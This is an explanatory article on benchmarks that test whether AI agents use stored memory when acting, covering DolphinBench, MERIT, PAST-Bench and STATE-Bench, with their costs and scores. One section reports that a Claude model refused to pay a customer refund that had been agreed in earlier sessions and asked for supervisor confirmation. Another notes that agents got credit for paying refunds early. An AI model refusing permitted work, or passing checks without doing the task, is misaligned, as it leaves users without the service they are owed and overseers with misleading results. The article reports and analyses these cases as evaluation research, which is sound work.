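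A utilization rate of 100% is therefore not the goal, and nobody knows what the right rate would be. Claude's rate was highest for health (71%) and lowest for neutral tastes such as the tea (57%). A sensible person might show a similar pattern, but it could also be that the connection was easier to see in the health requests.

InMind avoids most of this problem by using dangers and legal restrictions that its experts could check, but a few of its tasks are debatable. In one, a user who has just accepted a job at Google asks whether Apple shares are a good investment, and the expected reply warns about a conflict of interest. Many new employees would find the warning unnecessary. The benchmark's main result doesn't depend on such cases, since the gap in scores between having the fact and having to search for it is about 70 points.

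## September 2026: action tests checked with and without the memory

InMind could attribute an assistant's failed request to its memory, because the same model usually gave good advice when the fact was in its prompt. Results from the earlier action tests are harder to interpret. An agent may fail a MemoryArena task because the task is too hard for it, whatever it remembers, or it may get a purchase right without any memory. Mem2ActBench discards requests that a model can complete without the history, but keeps many that a model fails even with the right memories.

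In September 2026, three researchers at Mem0 released *DolphinBench*, a benchmark for which they tried each task with and without the message history before including it. An agent is given several years of messages from a fictional office worker and then does 200 small jobs for that person. The three workers are Morgan, who runs a startup; Alex, who looks after a company's computer infrastructure; and Riley, a product manager. Each has sent between 3,400 and 5,128 messages, or about 500,000 tokens.

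Language models wrote the histories from an outline of each worker's life, which they expanded into quarterly plans, then weekly events, then messages. Only the worker's messages exist in advance. The agent writes replies as it goes through them, and its memory system stores what it will need later.

### Ordering Morgan's coffee

In a conversation one January, Morgan mentions a habit: "still doing blue bottle if i'm out early enough." After the agent has gone through the whole history, it gets a new request: "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The request doesn't name a café, so the agent has to realize that Morgan's old messages may identify one, find the remark about Blue Bottle, a café chain, and call the ordering tool with Blue Bottle as the restaurant.

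A program checks that the order went through, and an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, checks that the restaurant is Blue Bottle. Across the benchmark, programs check anything exact, such as a date or an identifier, and the judge checks meaning, such as whether an email conveys a particular decision. A task passes only if every check passes. It fails if the agent sends an email with the right content to the wrong person, even if the agent also sends that person a different email.

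The team avoided phrases such as "the way I usually do it", which Mem2ActBench deliberately includes in its requests, but the coffee order still contains two cues. The words "out early" appear in both the remark and the request, so even a keyword search could connect them. The agent presumably also has to give the ordering tool a café, so it can tell that something is missing, whereas the request for macarons looked complete without the allergy.

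### Two runs with the messages, two without

Before accepting a task, the team ran it four times with GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model. Two runs included the original messages that the task depends on, and the other two omitted them but kept everything else the same. The team kept a task if the model completed it both times with the messages and failed it both times without them. The team also inspected the runs to check that the failures came from missing information rather than a broken tool.

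A task that passes this check can be done and depends on the history. The check would catch most errors like the 99 wrong answers in LoCoMo, because a wrong answer key would mark a model's correct answer as a failure even when the model had the evidence. The best set-up failed 176 of the 600 tasks, though the same model had completed each of them twice when given the messages. Nearly all of these failures must therefore involve the memory, but the score doesn't separate retrieval failures from application failures.

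Two runs are a small sample, though. If an agent without the history guessed the right café 30% of the time, it would fail both runs 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so about half of such tasks would pass the check.

The team also ran the check with only one of the three models it tested. The other two might guess differently, and their low scores could partly reflect tasks they can't do even with the right messages in front of them. Comparisons between models also favour GPT-5.6 Luna, because the benchmark includes only tasks it has completed.

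### Accuracy, cost and delay

A system can raise its accuracy by having an expensive model reread the whole history before every request. DolphinBench therefore requires each result to include the median time per task and the total cost for the history and the tasks. The table covers the 13 official runs. Hermes is an open-source program that lets a model use tools and keep notes between conversations, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Cost and time are for GPT-5.6 Luna only.

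| Memory | Hermes, GPT-5.6 Luna | Cost | Seconds per task | Hermes, MiniMax M3 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 65.7% | $61 | 44 | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| Mem0 | 70.7% | $96 | 38 | 47.8% | 32.3% |
| Hindsight | 69.5% | $85 | 55 | 41.0% | – |
| Honcho | 68.5% | $143 | 45 | 47.3% | 35.8% |
| Supermemory | 59.2% | $346 | 53 | 20.0% | – |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 scored five points higher than Hermes's own notes and cost about $35 more. Each score has a margin of error of almost four points, so the order of Mem0, Hindsight and Honcho may be due to chance. Mem0 helped MiniMax M3 more, adding 21 points. It had also greatly improved a weak model's score on the tests of stated preferences.

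Claude Code with its built-in memory was the fastest set-up, at 32 seconds per task, but passed only 26.3% of the tasks. An agent that doesn't search its memory will finish quickly, so speed is an advantage only if accuracy is good. These runs were also by far the most expensive, at $1,133 to $1,831, and the team doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 did so poorly.

Mem0 wrote this benchmark and its product leads two of the three groups, so the results deserve some suspicion. However, Mem0 published a result in which Honcho beat it, and released the full record of every run in the table, so rivals can check the grading.

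The team lists several limits. Each task requires only one to four graded actions, so the benchmark doesn't test long chains of work. The agent goes through the whole history before the first task, whereas a real assistant would receive new messages and tasks together. The apps are simulated and never go down, and three office workers don't represent law, medicine or customer support. The results also lack a full-context baseline, although 500,000 tokens would fit in the million-token windows of some current models.

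### An outside run with a newer model

In November, *Evaluating Memanto on DolphinBench for AI Agents* (Khan, Rahnema and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 83.8% for the memory system Memanto. The run cost $10.86 and took a median of 15 seconds per task. It came from outside Mem0, but several of the researchers work for the company that makes Memanto.

Khan and colleagues used the same agent program and judge as the official runs but a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning set to medium instead of high and six steps allowed per conversation instead of 60. They acknowledge that these differences prevent them from crediting the 13-point lead to Memanto. They did not run GPT-6 Luna with a rival memory system or without memory. A run without memory would matter because only the older model had been shown to fail the tasks without it, and a newer one might guess better.

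They suggest that Memanto may help because it returns up to 50 memories and leaves out only those it rates irrelevant. The agent is therefore likely to see both an old preference and its revision, and can work out which is current. They haven't tested this explanation, and an earlier benchmark suggests that returning both versions can cause errors.

### When a stored fact has changed

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduced that benchmark, MERIT, in July. An agent works through a series of short sessions in customer support, IT operations or personal assistance, using tools that change a small database. For example, a customer might agree to a $40 refund but tell the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, the customer and the agent change the amount to $55. When the customer asks for the agreed refund in the last session, only a payment of $55 counts as correct.

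Success is a condition φ on the database, such as "this order has a $55 refund". If s₀ is the state of the database when the session starts and s₁ its state when the session ends, the agent succeeds only if

φ(s₀) is false and φ(s₁) is true.

The first half of the rule came from early trials in which agents paid the refund as soon as the customer agreed to it. The condition already held when the final session began, so the agents got credit without doing anything in that session.

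A program also checks that the needed value appears nowhere in the last session's instructions or in the starting database. In the first experiments, the agent without memory completed none of the memory-dependent tasks. On tasks that didn't need memory in the same simulated world, it succeeded 83% to 100% of the time, so the tools and instructions worked.

MERIT has three difficulty levels. Easy tasks need one stored fact, medium tasks need several, and hard tasks need a fact that has changed since the agent first received it. The table shows the percentage success rate on the hard tasks, averaged over the three domains.

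| Memory | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier transcripts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 91 | 97 | 90 |
| Similarity search | 48 | 58 | 72 |

Similarity search did worst with all three models. In the first experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, the search returned the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The other 25 were application failures. The search had returned the old and new values together with nothing to show which was newer, and the agent sometimes chose the old one or asked the user. A summary or an overwriting store would already have dropped the old value. Combining the fact store with the search did worse than the fact store alone, because the search brought the old values back.

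An action test is stricter here than a question, because a reply to a LongMemEval question can mention both the old fact and the new one, but a refund has only one amount. According to Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026), the company's current software keeps old facts instead of overwriting them, and an old fact can come up beside its replacement. The software still scores 93.6% on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions. MERIT doesn't show how Mem0 would handle the refund, because Mishra and Mishra tested their own simple version of each type of memory instead of products.

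The scores depended heavily on which versions they chose. When they replaced a summary that cut off the text with one written by a language model, its score on the hard support tasks rose from 0% to 100%. Replacing hand-written extraction rules with a language model lowered the fact store's score on medium IT tasks from 100% to 40%. Overwriting old facts may not always be enough. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes a test from another study in which the stored facts had been reversed. An agent scored 0.31 with no memory, and 0.21 both with a memory that only added facts and with one in which the latest entry won.

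Agents given the full transcripts scored 100% partly because MERIT's histories are short. An agent that reread all its earlier sessions used about 2,900 tokens per session in the easy support tasks, whereas a DolphinBench history has 500,000. MERIT therefore hardly tests whether a system can find a remark among thousands of others, though it does test whether an agent acts on the current value.

### A model that remembered and refused

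Mishra and Mishra also ran the hard support tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model available to them. With the full transcripts, it succeeded in only 75% of cases. In the failed cases, it quoted the right amounts but declined to pay, noting that the revised figure came only from what the customer had said in chat, and asked for a supervisor to confirm it.

This may be the right behaviour, since a customer who pushes an amount up over several sessions looks much like somebody trying to cheat the company. But a benchmark that scores only completed tasks counts the behaviour as a memory failure. Mishra and Mishra advise comparing each model's scores with its own score on full transcripts, which would reveal the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% on full transcripts and 75% with similarity search. Each of these results comes from a single set of tasks in one domain, but Sonnet 5's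 low scores on DolphinBench are unlikely to come from a general reluctance to act on remembered facts.

### What a successful task costs

MERIT counts the tokens used by both the agent and the memory, and divides the gain in success by the extra cost:

gain per dollar = (success with memory − success without) / (cost with memory − cost without)

On the easy support tasks, the fact store raised the success rate from 0% to 100% and the cost per session from $0.00046 to $0.00066. That is 4,839 extra successes per extra dollar, calculated from the unrounded costs. Giving the model all its earlier transcripts produced 1,222 to 1,741 extra successes per extra dollar, depending on the domain, so it was never the best value.

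A mediocre memory can have the highest ratio. In IT operations, similarity search was the best value on the easy tasks but succeeded in only 35% of the hard ones. All the memories cost a fraction of a cent per successful task, much less than paying a customer the wrong refund. Mishra and Mishra conclude that reliability should decide the choice, which seems right at these prices.

### Switching the memory off

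DolphinBench removes the tasks that a model can complete without the history. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps such tasks and subtracts the score the agent gets without memory. Each of its 26 scenarios is a sequence of sessions in which an agent learns something it needs later, such as a preference or a procedure. The benchmark runs each later session twice, with and without access to what the agent saved, using the same prompt, tools and grader.

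The agents scored about 0.5 out of 1 without any memory. Memory raised Hermes's score from 0.52 to 0.71 with GLM-5.1 and from 0.57 to 0.73 with Kimi K2.6. Memory contributed 0.17 of the final score with Kimi. That gain was 0.33 when the agent had to remember simple facts and 0.03 when it had to remember procedures. Testing with and without memory doubles the number of runs, but it measures the contribution of memory for every model tested, while DolphinBench ran its check once, with one model.

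Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark focused on procedures. In its 450 travel, customer support and shopping tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The researchers run each task five times and report both the average completion rate and the share of tasks that succeeded all five times, called pass^5. Pass^5 is much stricter, since an agent that completes a task 80% of the time would succeed in all five independent runs only 33% of the time. GPT-5.1 with no memory succeeded all five times on about 30% of the travel tasks.

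These tasks don't require memory of a particular customer, since the agent can find what it needs by using its tools and asking questions. The memory track, described in Microsoft's *STATE-Bench* (2026), supplies records of earlier runs, from which a memory system can extract lessons for new tasks. Because the tasks are designed to be solvable without those lessons, a no-memory run is essential for judging what they add. In *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026), Microsoft reports an improvement of about 5% on STATE-Bench and a similar test when it turned on its own memory for procedures. Microsoft doesn't say whether that means five percentage points, or how many runs it compared.

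*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) compares tasks that a particular memory should help with to similar tasks that it shouldn't help with. Stored experience made no difference on two sets of coding problems, SciCode and SWE-bench Verified.

### Compared with the cost of asking questions

Action tests are harder to build than question-answering tests. Mem0's team needed simulated versions of email, calendar and other apps, a set of checks for each task, and at least 2,400 verification runs for the 600 tasks it kept. MERIT uses a simpler world with tasks generated by a program, and Mishra and Mishra ran 23,440 sessions for only $42.57.

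An action test needn't use more tokens than a question-answering test. A system has to read about 57 million tokens for LongMemEval's 500 questions, while DolphinBench's 600 tasks share three histories totaling 1.5 million tokens. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) used over 20 billion tokens on more than 200 runs of LongMemEval and two other benchmarks, and found that 90 of 99 results from dedicated memory systems were worse than plain RAG.

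Reading the history also accounts for most of the cost of DolphinBench. According to the official records, the agent's 600 tasks cost $3 to $8 with GPT-5.6 Luna, out of a total of $58 to $97 for the agent. A company would pay for the reading once and could then give the agent tasks for years, so the total overstates the cost of each additional task.

The delays are harder to compare. Mem0 reports a median of 0.88 seconds per search on LoCoMo, while a DolphinBench task with Mem0 took a median of 38 seconds. Even if the agent searches several times, most of the 38 seconds probably goes to the model's reasoning and its use of the apps. Time per task is therefore a poor measure of the memory system unless the agent's model and settings stay the same.
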